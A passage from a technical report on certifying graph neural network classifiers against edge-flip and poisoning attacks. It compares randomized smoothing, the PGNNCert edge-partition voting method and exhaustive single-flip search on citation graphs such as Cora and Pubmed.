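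The certificate seems to offer little more than ignoring the links would. With β = 0.7, each random version links a Cora paper to about 810 papers chosen at random and perhaps three of its real neighbours, so very little information about the real links survives. A network that ignores the links can't be attacked through them, and such a network reached an accuracy of 0.56 in the comparison at the start of this report, although that comparison used different test nodes.

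Adding fewer false links in the random versions would keep more of the graph's information but would weaken the certificate. If the random versions add each missing link with probability 0.1% and delete each real one with probability 30%, a link added by an attacker appears in 70% of the versions instead of 0.1%, so votes for other labels could grow 700-fold. The original label would then be certifiably safe only if it had won more than 99.9% of the votes.

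### Voting over pieces of the graph

The smoothing that Wang and colleagues use protects a network whose weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the false edge also changes the weights. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* by limiting how much of the training any one edge can affect.

PGNNCert sorts the edges into 50 groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the names of an edge's two nodes into a group number. It trains a separate network on each group, using all the nodes and features but only that group's edges. The 50 networks then vote on each label. An added or deleted edge belongs to one group and affects only one network, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. If a label beats its closest rival by 30 votes to 20, five changed edges can at most produce a tie.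 Unlike the guarantee from smoothing, this one is certain, and it holds however the affected network is trained.

A second version groups edges by the node that sends the message, which protects better against added nodes. Flipping one edge can then alter two networks, one for each direction. With 60 groups, this version had a certified accuracy of 0.588 on Cora-ML when an attacker could alter up to 25 networks, so its certified accuracy against a single edge flip was at least 0.588.

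The edge version of PGNNCert, which divides the edges into groups, lowered a GCN's accuracy without an attack from 0.73 to 0.68 on Cora-ML and from 0.86 to 0.83 on Pubmed, but raised it from 0.66 to 0.67 on Citeseer. It also requires training 50 networks instead of one. As with smoothing, much of the protection probably comes from using the links very little. A fiftieth of Cora-ML's edges is about 160 links for 2,810 papers, so most papers have no links in any given group, and the networks mostly agree because their inputs are mostly the same features.

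### Combining attacks and certificates

A successful attack gives an upper limit on a node's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower limit. If an attack changes a paper's label with five flips and a certificate proves that two flips cannot, the smallest number that works is three, four or five. Accuracy can be bounded in the same way. PGNNCert's accuracy on Cora-ML was 0.675 without an attack, so its worst-case accuracy with 25 altered networks lies between 0.588 and 0.675. When Li, Pang and colleagues attacked it with Metattack, accuracy was still 0.675 after 20 changes and 0.661 after 40. The worst-case accuracy may therefore be near the top of the range, but a stronger attack could still reduce accuracy further.

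When a network's weights are fixed, exhaustive search can determine exactly which papers in Cora are vulnerable to a single edge flip. One run of a GCN on an altered graph labels every paper, so running it once for each of Cora's 3,665,278 possible flips finds every single-edge attack, direct or indirect. At a thousand runs per second, this takes about an hour. A paper whose label never changes is certifiably robust to any single flip, without relaxation or sampling.

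Chen and colleagues did this for the flips that touch each target. Adding one edge changed the GCN's label for 79.6% of Cora's papers and 84.7% of Citeseer's, while deleting one changed 14.3% and 13.8%. Every paper vulnerable to a deletion was also vulnerable to an addition. One vulnerable Cora paper had a degree of 12, and all the papers within two steps of it belonged to its own class. The remaining 20.4% of Cora's papers and 15.3% of Citeseer's are provably safe from any single change to their own links. The Cora result is consistent with MiBTack's, although Chen and colleagues tested all the papers, including those that the GCN had already misclassified.

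Exhaustive search works equally well on a defended network. It makes designing adaptive attacks unnecessary at this budget because it tries every flip, including those a filter would miss, and needs no gradient. Testing every single-edge change to the links of the 50 targets in one of the benchmark's Cora runs would mean running GNNGuard about 135,000 times, which would take a few minutes at the same speed. This would give the exact share of those targets whose prediction one such change can alter, whatever the attacker knows about the defence.

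The search becomes impractical for larger graphs and for poisoning. At a thousand runs per second, testing all 194 million possible flips in Pubmed would take more than two days, and testing all 14.3 billion in OGB-arXiv would take more than five months. Both estimates are optimistic, because each run takes longer on a larger graph. Testing one OGB-arXiv paper against changes to its own links is still feasible, with 169,342 runs. In poisoning, each flip requires training a new network, and the answer can differ between training runs. PGNNCert avoids this problem because its proof does not depend on the result of training the affected network.
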